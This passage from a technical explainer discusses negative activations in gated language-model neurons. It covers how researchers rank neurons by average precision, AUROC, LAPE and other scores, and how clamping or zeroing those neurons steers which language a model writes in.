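| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

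On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while the matched control slightly improved their scores. The drops on BLiMP were much smaller, so the models had not lost grammar as a whole. Compared with the matched control, Llama made more errors when predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles in ordinary text, but not when predicting nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

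Eight tests of reasoning, general knowledge and reading gave the opposite result in Llama. Average error rose by about 4 percentage points with the Wasserstein neurons and by about 11 with the matched control. In Mistral, the increases were about 1 and 8 points. The Wasserstein intervention therefore does not seem to have done more damage of every kind.

The results for Qwen3 are less clear. Its average error on the eight tests rose by about 2.0 points with the Wasserstein neurons and 1.7 with the matched control, so there was no reversal. Grammar performance still fell more with the Wasserstein intervention, but the gap was only 0.7 points on BLiMP and 3.8 on TSE. The evidence for a special link between negative gates and grammar comes mainly from Llama and Mistral.

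### Where the damage arises

Most of the harm starts early in the network. When Kong and colleagues changed only the first four layers of Llama, errors on words like "ever" rose by 20 percentage points. Changing later groups of layers alone raised errors less, but the errors accumulated as they added more groups.

The researchers also took the 5% of neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances at the end of Pythia 1.4B's training and tested them at checkpoints throughout training. Zeroing these neurons' negative values harmed grammar more at checkpoints where their distributions had moved further from a bell curve. The two controls showed little or no such trend. If the negative values were only a side effect of the activation function, there would be no obvious reason for them to become more important in this way.

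Kong and colleagues also found that the intervention harmed Llama's layers more if their neurons often separated similar inputs by giving both of them negative values. But setting negative values to zero makes any two of them identical, whereas a positive and a negative value stay distinct. Kong and colleagues note this problem and treat the result as suggestive.

### Is it the size of the values or their sign?

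Kong and colleagues compared four changes to the gates of Wasserstein neurons, using perplexity as the measure:

- **Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive inputs only** made very little difference.
- **Setting negative inputs to zero** was the original intervention.
- **Setting positive inputs to zero** did more damage than setting negative ones to zero, so the positive side still carries most of the information.
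- **Reversing the sign of negative outputs**, so that −0.2 becomes +0.2, did the most damage when they changed 2% of neurons. Perplexity went from 6.50 to 2,277.

*Positive and Negative Neurons* concludes from the last result that the sign itself carries essential information, since reversing it keeps every value's size. That seems right, but the comparison with zeroing is not quite fair. Replacing −0.2 with 0 changes the gate by 0.2, while replacing it with +0.2 changes it by 0.4, so the reversal moves the residual stream twice as far. Tripling the negative values would move the stream as far as the reversal does, but in the opposite direction, and would better test whether the sign matters more than the size of the change.

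The main experiment has a similar gap. Zeroing a neuron's negative gates removes both the differences between them, such as the difference between "for" and "the" in the Pythia neuron, and their average, which later layers may depend on as a constant. Mean patching, which replaces each negative value with the neuron's average negative value, would remove only the differences. If grammar still collapsed, we could be more confident that the model uses them.

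It's also unclear whether grammar depends on the negative values in particular. The test that set positive values to zero measured only perplexity, so the positive values of the same neurons might matter just as much for TSE.

### From grammar to a chosen behaviour

Even with these gaps, the Llama and Mistral results are good evidence that trained models use the dip, but they don't show how our researcher can get French. Kong and colleagues removed values and saw an ability deteriorate, but they never set a neuron to a value to get a particular output. A comparable experiment on control would make a model write a plural verb where it would have written a singular one. Many neurons could be necessary for writing good sentences in any language but useless for choosing between languages.

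The results also don't show that she should change the neurons whose values fall with French. Kong and colleagues selected neurons by the shape of their distributions, without considering a target behaviour, and a negative value can be higher or lower than the neuron's value on other texts.

Inside the dip, even the direction of a correlation can depend on whether she records the neuron's value before or after the activation function. Suppose a plain GELU neuron has a dot product of −0.75 on "the" and −4 on "for", so its value before the activation function is higher on "the". GELU falls as its input rises from −4 to −0.75, so the value after the activation function is lower on "the" (−0.17) than on "for" (about −0.0001). The same neuron could therefore be at the top of one ranking for "the" and at the bottom of another.

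She should avoid replacing negative values with zero before she ranks the neurons, because that would give this neuron the same value for "the" and "for" and hide some of the neurons that distinguish one language from another. But she could keep every negative value in her recordings and still change only the neurons whose values rise with French.

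## Ranking neurons and selecting from the top and the bottom

The researcher who wants French has now recorded every neuron's values on every text, including the negative ones. She has too many neurons to inspect one by one, so she needs a score for how well each neuron's values separate French from other texts, and a rule for which neurons to keep.

A widely used procedure comes from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, who wanted GPT-2 to write about a chosen concept, such as birds, or "lead" in the sense of the metal. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted it to languages. For French, the steps are:

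1. Label every French text 1 and every other text 0. Kojima and colleagues used 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese), so French had 500 positive texts and 2,500 negative ones.
2. Run the model on each text and record every neuron's value at every token.
3. Pool the values, so that each neuron has one number per text. Suau and colleagues took the maximum over the tokens, and Kojima and colleagues took the mean.
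4. Compute each neuron's average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well high values pick out the French texts.
5. Sort the neurons from the highest AP to the lowest.
6. Select. Suau and colleagues kept the *k* neurons at the top. Kojima and colleagues kept *k* from the top and *k* from the bottom, usually with *k* = 1,000.

The maximum suits a concept like "bird", which may appear in only one word of a sentence. A French text is in French throughout, so Kojima and colleagues used the mean to find neurons that respond consistently. The choice also affects whether the ranking can find neurons whose activation falls in response to a concept. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on most words and −3 on "bird". In a ten-word sentence that mentions a bird once, the maximum is 1, the same as in a sentence without birds, but the mean drops from 1 to 0.6. With maximum pooling, a search at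 the bottom of the ranking would therefore miss this neuron.

### How average precision works

To compute a neuron's AP, sort the texts from its highest value to its lowest and go down the list. At each French text, note what fraction of the texts so far are French. AP is the mean of these fractions. If there are $P$ French texts and the $i$-th of them is at rank $r_i$, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

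Take six texts, two of them French, and three neurons:

| Ranks of the French texts | Calculation | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 and 6 | (1/5 + 2/6) / 2 | 0.27 |

The neuron with an AP of 1 always has higher activations on French texts, and the one with an AP of 0.27 separates the two groups of texts just as well because its activations are always lower on French. The neuron with an AP of 0.45 does not separate them. The two French texts can occupy 15 different pairs of ranks, and the median AP of those pairs is 0.45, so neurons that have nothing to do with French collect in the middle of the ranking.

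The *top-k neurons* are the *k* neurons with the highest AP, whose values are higher when the target behaviour is present. The *bottom-k neurons* are the *k* neurons with the lowest AP, whose values are lower when the behaviour is present, so they are not the least relevant neurons.

AP depends only on how a neuron's values order the texts, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change its AP. Neurons A, B and D of the five invented neurons would therefore be near the top, and C and E near the bottom, whatever the signs of their activations or effects. Kojima and colleagues write that top neurons correspond to positive activation values and bottom neurons to negative ones. Their histograms show this tendency, but the ranking doesn't guarantee it.

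### Why Kojima and colleagues added the bottom

Suau and colleagues called the neurons with the highest AP "expert units". They described low-AP units as poor experts and left the study of their influence on the output for future work. They did have evidence from GPT-2 that the ranking was useful near the top. They gave the model the opening "The nurse said that" and set 30 neurons at a time to their typical values for the concept "man". The 30 highest-ranked neurons made "he" most likely, and the effect tended to shrink for groups further down, with some exceptions around ranks 90 to 150. But we would expect a weaker effect just below the top whether the neurons at the very bottom are useless or have activations that reliably fall when the concept is present.

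Kojima and colleagues objected that keeping only the top neurons leaves out those with a strong *negative* correlation, which might be just as closely tied to a language. They found some support for this before changing any neurons. In the multilingual models XGLM and BLOOM and in Llama 2, the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 neurons by AP were mostly in the first and last few layers, while the 1,000 around the median were mostly in the middle layers. If the bottom neurons were irrelevant to the language, they should have been distributed across the layers like the median group.

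This does not show that the bottom neurons help to produce a language. To test that, Kojima and colleagues had to intervene on the neurons. On average, changing both the top and bottom groups produced the target language more often than changing either group alone.

### The two ends of the AP scale

AP has far more room above chance than below it. With 500 French texts among 3,000, a neuron that orders the texts at random has an AP of about 0.17, roughly the proportion of French texts. The highest possible AP is 1. The lowest occurs when the French texts fill ranks 2,501 to 3,000:

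$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\frac{i}{2500+i} \approx 0.09$$

So a perfect rising neuron has an AP 0.83 above chance, while a perfect falling neuron has an AP only 0.08 below it. If the researcher kept only neurons whose AP differed from chance by more than 0.1, she would exclude every falling neuron, even a perfect one.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, doesn't have this problem. It is the same measure as the AUC in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, but the two classes are French and other texts instead of active and inactive tokens. The three neurons in the six-text example have AUROCs of 1, 0.5 and 0. Chance is 0.5 whatever the proportion of French texts, so a neuron can score as far below chance as above it.

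Kojima and colleagues took a fixed number of neurons from each end, so the short lower range did not stop them from finding falling neurons. It could still have affected which ones they found, because AP gives much more weight to mistakes at the top of the list. Suppose one English text ranks above all 500 French texts, and the other 2,499 non-French texts rank below them. The neuron's AP is then 0.988 instead of 1. If the neuron's sign is reversed, the English text ranks below all the French texts and the other 2,499 rank above them. AP is then only 0.00003 above its minimum.

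This means that AP can change its mind about which of two neurons is better when their signs are reversed. Here are two more neurons, again with six texts:

| Neuron | Ranks of the French texts | AP | AUROC | Ranks after reversal | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 5 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 2 and 6 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Q | 2 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 4 and 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Before the reversal, P has the higher AP, so it ranks ahead of Q for the top group. After the reversal, Q ranks ahead of P for the bottom group because its AP is lower. By AUROC, Q is further from chance both times. For a gated neuron recorded at the gate-times-up product, where the sign is only a convention, selecting by AP would make the choice between P and Q depend on that convention. It's hard to say how much this matters in practice, but it should matter mainly for neurons near the cut-off, since a neuron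 that separates the languages perfectly is at one end of the ranking under either score.

The bottom group also depends on which texts count as "other". If the researcher compared French only with English, a neuron that responded to English would be at the bottom for French, but with six languages it may not be. If a neuron's activations are high on the 500 English texts and equally low on the other five languages, including French, the French texts are scattered at random over ranks 501 to 3,000. The neuron's AP for French is then about 0.13, halfway between chance and the minimum. A neuron reaches the minimum only if its activations are lower on French than on every other language.

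The overlaps that Kojima and colleagues report fit this. In the smallest XGLM model, the 2,000 neurons chosen for French (top and bottom together) and the 2,000 chosen for English had only 41 in common, so very few of the bottom neurons for French can have been top neurons for English. Related languages sometimes shared more, such as Spanish and French, which had 168 in common in the smallest BLOOM model.

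### Rankings in which the bottom is unimportant

Other research uses "bottom" in nearly the opposite sense. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal values. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. They ranked the neurons by the *absolute* size of their weights, so a weight of −2 counted as much as +2. Neurons with large positive or negative weights therefore ranked at the top, and those with weights near zero ranked at the bottom.

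To check the ranking, they set all but 20% of the values to zero and measured how often the probe was still right about parts of speech. For BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, the results were:

| Values kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 96.04 |
| Top 20% | 90.16 |
| Random 20% | 28.45 |
| Bottom 20% | 16.86 |

The bottom neurons did worse than random ones, as expected if the ranking puts unimportant neurons last. In an AP ranking, by contrast, the bottom 20% would include the best falling neurons.

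An informative neuron can still have a small probe weight. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe can give nearly all the weight to one of them. Durrani and colleagues reduced this problem by training the probe with a penalty that favours spreading weight over groups of related neurons. AP scores each neuron separately, so it would give both neurons a high score.

### Scores that treat both directions alike

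The researcher could use a score that is high for both rising and falling neurons, instead of taking neurons from two ends of a list. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, did this for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Using RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they put trained vectors, known as soft prompts, in front of each text and recorded the neurons' activations at those positions.

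The neuron's average activation over the training texts served as a threshold. If its activation on a new text was above the threshold, they counted this as a prediction of label 1, and otherwise as a prediction of label 0. If a fraction Acc of these predictions was right, the neuron's *predictivity* was

$$\max(\text{Acc},\; 1 - \text{Acc})$$

A neuron that is wrong 90% of the time gets a predictivity of 0.9, because reversing its predictions would make them right 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared such neurons to inhibitory neurons, which also contribute to the brain's functions. They took each neuron's predictivity at its best soft-prompt position and averaged it over five training runs. On sentences from film reviews, the best single neuron was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its trained prompts. Predictivities were much lower when they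 counted only positive correlations.

Choosing the best neuron and position can raise scores by luck, but apparently not by much. In a model with random weights, the best neuron reached only 52.8% accuracy on the same task.

This score could mislead the researcher if only a sixth of her texts were French. An irrelevant neuron with an enormous value on one text would have an average above almost all its other values, so it would count as predicting that almost every text is not French. That would be right for about 2,500 of 3,000 texts, giving a predictivity of 0.83. With equal numbers of French and other texts, the same neuron would score about 0.5.

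Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, wanted a single ranking for a different reason. They pointed out that the method of Kojima and colleagues doesn't settle how many neurons to take from each end. They replaced AP with the *correlation ratio*, which is the proportion of the variation in a neuron's values that the labels account for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{S_B}{S_B + S_W}$$

$S_W$, the variation within the groups, is the sum of the texts' squared distances from the mean of their own group. $S_B$, the variation between the groups, is the sum of the squared distances between each group's mean and the overall mean, each multiplied by the number of texts in that group. The ratio is 0 if the two group means are equal, and 1 if the means differ and the texts within each group all have the same value.

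Suppose neuron C has values of −1.6 and −1.4 on two French texts, and −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0 on four others. The group means are −1.5 and −0.2, and the overall mean is about −0.63. This gives $S_B \approx 2.25$ and $S_W = 0.10$, so the correlation ratio is about 0.96. Multiplying all six values by any nonzero number, including −1, multiplies $S_B$ and $S_W$ by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. The score therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign and scale of a gated neuron.

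With the correlation ratio, the researcher could take the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons, and the mix of rising and falling ones would depend on the model. However, a few extreme texts can change the correlation ratio a lot because it uses squared distances. They would affect AUROC less, because it uses only the order of the values. Tezuka and Inoue applied the correlation ratio to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The neurons with the strongest correlations tended to be in the first and last layers, as Kojima and colleagues had found with AP.

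Neither predictivity nor the correlation ratio shows whether a neuron rises or falls. The researcher needs to know this if she plans to change the two groups separately, but not if she sets every selected neuron to its typical value on French texts, since that value will be high for a rising neuron and low for a falling one.

### Neurons with a different meaning at each end

All of these scores can miss a neuron that responds to the target with high values in some texts and low values in others. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, number 11158 in layer 30, that activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. If the target were pronouns in either language, this neuron's AP could be unremarkable, its AUROC close to 0.5 and its correlation ratio close to 0.

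Arora and colleagues list two automatic descriptions for each such neuron, one marked with a plus and one with a minus. A ranking could also treat the two ends separately by using Shabalin and Piotrowski's split, which turns each activation $a$ into two numbers, $\max(a, 0)$ and $\max(-a, 0)$, before pooling over tokens. The neuron for "it" and Russian pronouns would then become two features, and both could get high scores.

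Splitting would move some neurons from one end of the AP ranking to the other. When the text is in French, the negative feature of neuron C, $\max(-a, 0)$, rises from 0.2 to 1.5, so it would move to the top. The negative feature of neuron B falls from 0.25 to 0.1, so it would move to the bottom. Neuron E, which falls from 1.8 to 0.4, would stay at the bottom. These examples assume that each neuron keeps the same sign on all texts. There would still be a bottom group after splitting, made up of features that are less active when the text is in French.

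### What LAPE leaves out

A popular alternative to AP doesn't use the size of a neuron's values at all. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE. For each neuron and each language $k$, they found the fraction $p_k$ of tokens on which the value after the activation function was above zero. In a gated model this is the gate's value, without the up product. They then divided each fraction by the sum over all languages, to get shares that add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the shares:

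$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad\qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

The entropy is low if one or two languages have most of the total, and highest if all the shares are equal. With the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used, the maximum is about 1.95. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE. In at least one language, a neuron's $p_k$ also had to be above the 95th percentile of all the fractions. In Llama 2 70B, this meant being above zero on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to programming languages and got similar thresholds, 53.1% for CodeLlama 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

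Here are four invented neurons, with French as the target and six other languages:

| Neuron | Above zero on French | Above zero on each other language | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually positive only on French | 60% | 5% | 1.23 |
| Usually positive except on French | 5% | 60% | 1.84 |
| Always positive, but much higher on French | 100% | 100% | 1.95 |
| Never positive, but closer to zero on French | 0% | 0% | undefined |

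The first two neurons distinguish French from the other languages equally well. But the second has almost the maximum LAPE, because six of its seven shares are equal, so it looks like a neuron active in every language. The third has exactly the maximum. The fourth, which is like neuron B, has no shares to compute and would fail the threshold anyway. LAPE is designed to find neurons active mostly in one or two languages, and it cannot give a low score to a neuron *inactive* in only one.

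The thresholds probably remove noisy or uninformative neurons, as *Language Arithmetics* (2025) says, but they also remove neurons like the fourth. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still counts values above zero in the same way.

Even so, when Tang and colleagues set the neurons LAPE selected to zero, the model got worse mostly at the language they had selected them for. When they replaced the fractions with each neuron's mean activation, zeroing the selected neurons did more harm to other languages. But entropy is awkward to use with mean activations, because means can be negative and the shares it is calculated from can't.

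LAPE can miss neurons whose activations are mostly negative, which may also affect how many neurons it finds for each language. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. They suggested that English needs fewer specific neurons because it dominates the training data. But most of the English-specific neurons in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* had negative average activations on English text, and LAPE would probably miss many neurons like these.

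### Which values count as neurons

The studies also rank different sets of neurons. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 neurons in Llama 2 7B, or 42,496 in each of its 32 layers. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 in the same model, or 11,008 per layer, which is the number of gated feed-forward neurons.

An appendix by Suau and colleagues accounts for the difference. They ranked the outputs of all the matrix multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers, apart from the attention scores themselves. GPT-2 Large has a residual stream of 1,280 numbers and 36 pairs of attention and feed-forward layers. In each pair, these outputs contain nine times 1,280 numbers, which makes 414,720 in all. The same rule gives exactly the total that Kojima and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B:

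| Output | Values per layer |
|---|---|
| Attention: queries, keys, values and output | 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 |
| Feed-forward: gate and up products | 2 × 11,008 = 22,016 |
| Feed-forward: output added to the stream | 4,096 |
| Total | 42,496 |

Queries and keys determine which tokens an attention layer takes information from, and values contain that information. The rule also reproduces the totals that Kojima and colleagues report for Llama 2 13B and for all the XGLM and BLOOM models. Tezuka and Inoue describe Kojima and colleagues' neurons as outputs of the activation function, but Llama 2 7B has only 352,256 of those, fewer than the total reported for it. In their own experiments, they used the gate-times-up product.

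Only about half of the values that Kojima and colleagues ranked in Llama 2 7B come from inside feed-forward neurons. The list includes each neuron's gate product and up product as separate values, but not the activation that multiplies its output vector. If Kojima's team recorded the same outputs as Suau and colleagues, which seems likely from the totals, the values also come from before the activation function. They can then be far below zero even in a plain GELU model like BLOOM, but a large negative value there means that the neuron's activation is close to zero.

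Most of the values in the Llama 2 list have an arbitrary sign. This is true of up products, as the reversal of gated neurons showed. It is also true of the entries of the attention layer's value vectors, because reversing one of them along with the weights applied to it changes nothing. Queries and keys can be reversed together, in matching pairs of entries. An entry of the residual stream can be reversed throughout the model, which flips the corresponding outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer. The architecture fixes the sign of only the 11,008 gate products, about a quarter of the list. For the rest, whether a value that tracks French ranks at the top or the bottom depends on the random weights at the start of training.

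## Setting the chosen neurons: which value and how many

The researcher now has one list of neurons whose values rise with French and another of neurons whose values fall. She still has to decide how many neurons to change and what values to give them. A method that works well for the rising neurons can push the falling ones the wrong way, so she has to make these choices before she can judge the second list.

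### What each intervention does to the two groups

Kojima and colleagues clamped every selected neuron to its median over the texts in the target language. While the model is writing English, a top-k neuron for French usually stands below its French median and a bottom-k neuron usually stands above it. Clamping therefore raises the top-k neurons and lowers the bottom-k ones. (On an individual token a top-k neuron may already be above its median, and then clamping lowers it.)

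Neither zeroing nor doubling uses any information about French. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*: they "silence" a neuron by setting it to 0 and "excite" it by doubling its current value. Zeroing changes an activation $a$ by $-a$ and doubling changes it by $+a$, so they move the neuron in opposite directions, and the sign of $a$ determines which way each moves it. The next table applies all three interventions to the five invented neurons, starting from their averages on texts in other languages. The last three columns give the change in activation.

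| Neuron | Group | Start | Clamp to French average | Zero | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top | 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | top | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| C | bottom | −0.2 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | top | 0.2 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| E | bottom | 1.8 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +1.8 |

Zeroing bottom neuron E moves it towards its French value of 0.4 and then past it. Zeroing bottom neuron C moves it from −0.2 to 0, away from its French value of −1.5. Doubling a negative value makes it more negative, which moves C towards its French value but moves top neuron B away from its own. So if the researcher doubled all her top-k neurons and zeroed all her bottom-k ones, B and C would both move away from their French values.

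Li and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing neurons with integrated gradients instead of correlation. They measure the gradients from zero to the neuron's current value, $a$. If the model is roughly linear, the result is about the activation times its effect per unit. Neuron C scores −0.2 × −0.3, or +0.06, so doubling its activation adds about 0.06 to the French score even though the activation becomes more negative. But the gradients are measured only from 0 to $a$, and doubling moves the neuron from $a$ to $2a$, where its effect may be different.

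### Is zero the same as "off"?

Zeroing removes a neuron's contribution to the stream, but the model may never have been trained to work without it. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that zero doesn't necessarily deactivate a neuron. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B to answer questions in English, tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese, and overwrote the neurons specific to the test language. In one experiment with Mistral Nemo, zeroing hardly changed the percentage of answers that were exactly right (39 to 39, 38 to 33 and 47 to 48). Setting the same neurons to the 10th percentile of their usual values reduced all three scores to 0.

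They recorded the gate's value after the activation function, which cannot fall below about −0.28 in these models. So wherever the 10th percentile was negative, it differed from zero by less than 0.3 per neuron, yet zeroing the neurons was harmless and setting them to the 10th percentile was disastrous. This result depended on how they had chosen the neurons. When they chose neurons with LAPE, zeroing did a lot of harm (39 to 13, 38 to 22 and 47 to 14), and for Hindi and Chinese it did more harm than the 10th percentile.

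Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, compared replacement values directly. They gave small models an unfinished factual sentence in Indonesian and looked at how probable the answer was in Indonesian and in a target language. They then overwrote the target language's LAPE neurons and counted how often the comparison shifted in the target's favour. These are the average percentages:

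| Replacement value | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sentence average in the target language | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Median sentence average in the target language | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Highest value in the current sentence | 65 | 79 | 64 |
| Zero | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| 10th percentile of the current sentence | 18 | 14 | 10 |

(The averages seem to include a 0 for Indonesian itself, so the true figures are about a fourteenth higher.)

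Setting neurons to their typical value in the target language clearly worked better than using any value derived from the Indonesian sentence, with no significant difference between using the median and the maximum. The results of zeroing varied widely by language. It shifted the models towards English in 84% to 100% of tests but towards Tamil in none. The score counts any shift, however small, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that the model would write in the target language 90% of the time. LAPE also selects neurons that are mostly active in the target language, so the comparison provides little evidence about what to do with falling neurons.

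Mean patching with non-French texts is the counterpart of clamping when the aim is to remove French instead of producing it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaces each selected neuron's value with its mean over the other languages, partly because this keeps the value within the neuron's usual range. On French text, this lowers a typical rising neuron and raises a typical falling one, the reverse of clamping. It also moves a neuron like B in the right direction, whereas zeroing would move B further in the French direction.

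All of these methods except doubling give a neuron the same value on every token, so later layers lose any information the neuron carried about individual words. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) instead uses a linear map from one distribution of values to another. If a neuron averages 0.5 on English and 2.0 on French with the same spread, the map adds 1.5 to every value and keeps the differences between tokens. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the values move.

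### When is one group enough?

Suppose a model is about to continue in English, but will continue in French if the French score rises by 2. The researcher can change two neurons. Neuron P is more active on French text, and each unit of its activation adds 1 to the French score. Neuron N is less active on French text, and each unit of its activation subtracts 1. P's activation is now 0.2 and N's is 0.9, while their typical values on French text are 1.5 and −0.3.

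| Neurons clamped | Change in the French score | Enough if 2 is needed? | Enough if 1 is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 1 × (1.5 − 0.2) = +1.3 | no | yes |
| N only | −1 × (−0.3 − 0.9) = +1.2 | no | yes |
| Both | 1.3 + 1.2 = +2.5 | yes | yes |

With the higher threshold, she needs to change both neurons, while changing either one is enough with the lower threshold. Even with the higher threshold, she could instead set P to 2.2, which is above its typical French value, or find another neuron like P. The example shows how changing both groups can succeed where changing one fails, but it doesn't show that falling neurons are necessary.

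For any number of neurons, if neuron $i$ moves from $a_i$ to $a'_i$ and has an effect of $e_i$ per unit, the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta s = \sum_{i} e_i\,(a'_i - a_i)$$

Clamping gives top-k neurons a positive displacement and bottom-k neurons a negative one, and it helps when a neuron's effect has the same sign as its displacement. Reversing a gated neuron's sign convention flips the sign of both its displacement and its effect, so their product, which is the neuron's term in the sum, stays the same. The formula treats neurons whose activations fall with French like any others, and leaving them out matters because it drops their terms from the sum.

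How much is lost by leaving them out? Put all the displacements into one long vector $d$, with one entry per neuron, and split it into a part $d_+$ for the rising neurons and a part $d_-$ for the falling ones. The two parts have no nonzero entries in common, so they are perpendicular. If $d_+$ contains a fraction $f$ of the squared length of $d$, then

$$\cos(d_+, d) = \frac{d_+ \cdot d}{|d_+|\,|d|} = \frac{|d_+|}{|d|} = \sqrt{f}$$

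For $f = 1/2$ the cosine is about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. In the earlier example, the squared displacement is 1.69 for P and 1.44 for N, so changing only P keeps 54% of the squared length and gives a cosine of about 0.73.

The researcher could try to make up for the missing half by moving the rising neurons twice as far. When the halves are equal,

$$2d_+ = d + (d_+ - d_-)$$

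The first term is the full change towards French that she wanted. The second adds an equally large change in a perpendicular direction, which is unrelated to the difference between French and other texts.

The cosine is calculated in the space of neuron values, but the rest of the model receives only what the neurons write into the stream. The cosine would be the same there if all the output vectors were perpendicular and equally long. A model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, though, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Half of the push may be enough or may have no visible effect, as the two thresholds show, so a cosine of 0.71 doesn't mean that the intervention works 71% of the time.

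### Where the simple sum fails

The argument assumes that a neuron's correlation with French matches its effect, which isn't true of neuron D. Clamping all five invented neurons to their French averages changes the score by +0.45 for A, +0.06 for B, +0.39 for C, −0.26 for D and 0 for E. The three top neurons (A, B and D) together contribute only +0.25, less than C, the only bottom neuron. If the researcher left D out, the top group would contribute +0.51 and she would have less reason to use C.

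The sum also treats each effect as constant. This assumption is doubtful at the gate of a SwiGLU layer, because opening the gate wider amplifies the up product whether it is positive or negative. This may partly explain an odd result in Rahmanisa and colleagues' comparison. The highest gate value in a sentence is at least as high as the value it replaces on every token, so using it should raise the Tamil neurons everywhere. Yet it shifted Qwen towards Tamil in only 1% of tests, while the neurons' typical Tamil values did so in 100%.

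Later layers may also strengthen the push or counteract it, and they rescale the stream before reading it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied what happens when someone adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a fixed vector $v$ to the stream. They write the model's final scores as

$$y(\alpha) = \text{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^{\top}$$

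where $h$ is the stream at that layer, LN is the final rescaling, $W$ converts the result into one score per token, and $R(\alpha)$ collects everything that the later layers add. Because those layers rescale their inputs, $R(\alpha)$ can't grow without limit. For a very large $\alpha$ the term $\alpha v$ therefore swamps the other two, and the scores no longer depend on the prompt at all.

For smaller pushes, they proved results for a simplified model and checked them on eleven language models. As $\alpha$ increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, while a few words keep becoming more likely until they dominate. The probability that the text shows the target concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, so an extra push has little effect near the bottom. The loss on ordinary text grows roughly with the square of $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. *How Controllable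 Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Stronger steering usually produced more of the target concept but eventually made the text less fluent and less faithful to the instructions. A combined score was highest at moderate strengths.

The loss in text quality grows with the square of how far a group is moved, which affects the choice between changing one group and changing both. If moving either group a certain distance raises the French score by 1 and lowers text quality by 1, and the two losses simply add up, then changing both groups raises the score by 2 and lowers quality by 2. Moving one group twice as far also raises the score by 2, but lowers quality by 4. Spreading the change over more neurons therefore does less damage, which favours including the bottom group. It equally favours adding more top-k neurons, as long as there are effective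 ones left.

### How many neurons to change

Suau and colleagues clamped different numbers of top-ranked units for "bird" in GPT-2 Large and had the model continue "Once upon a time". With 40 units, the text was about treasures and a horse. With 60, it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80, it described ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, only 0.048% of the ranked units, it ended by repeating the word "bird".

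Their explanation treats text generation as a product of two probabilities:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The first factor on the right is high if the text $x$ contains the concept $c$, and the second is high if $x$ is plausible text. Clamping more units increases the first factor. Clamping a few units barely affects the second, but clamping many eventually makes the text implausible.

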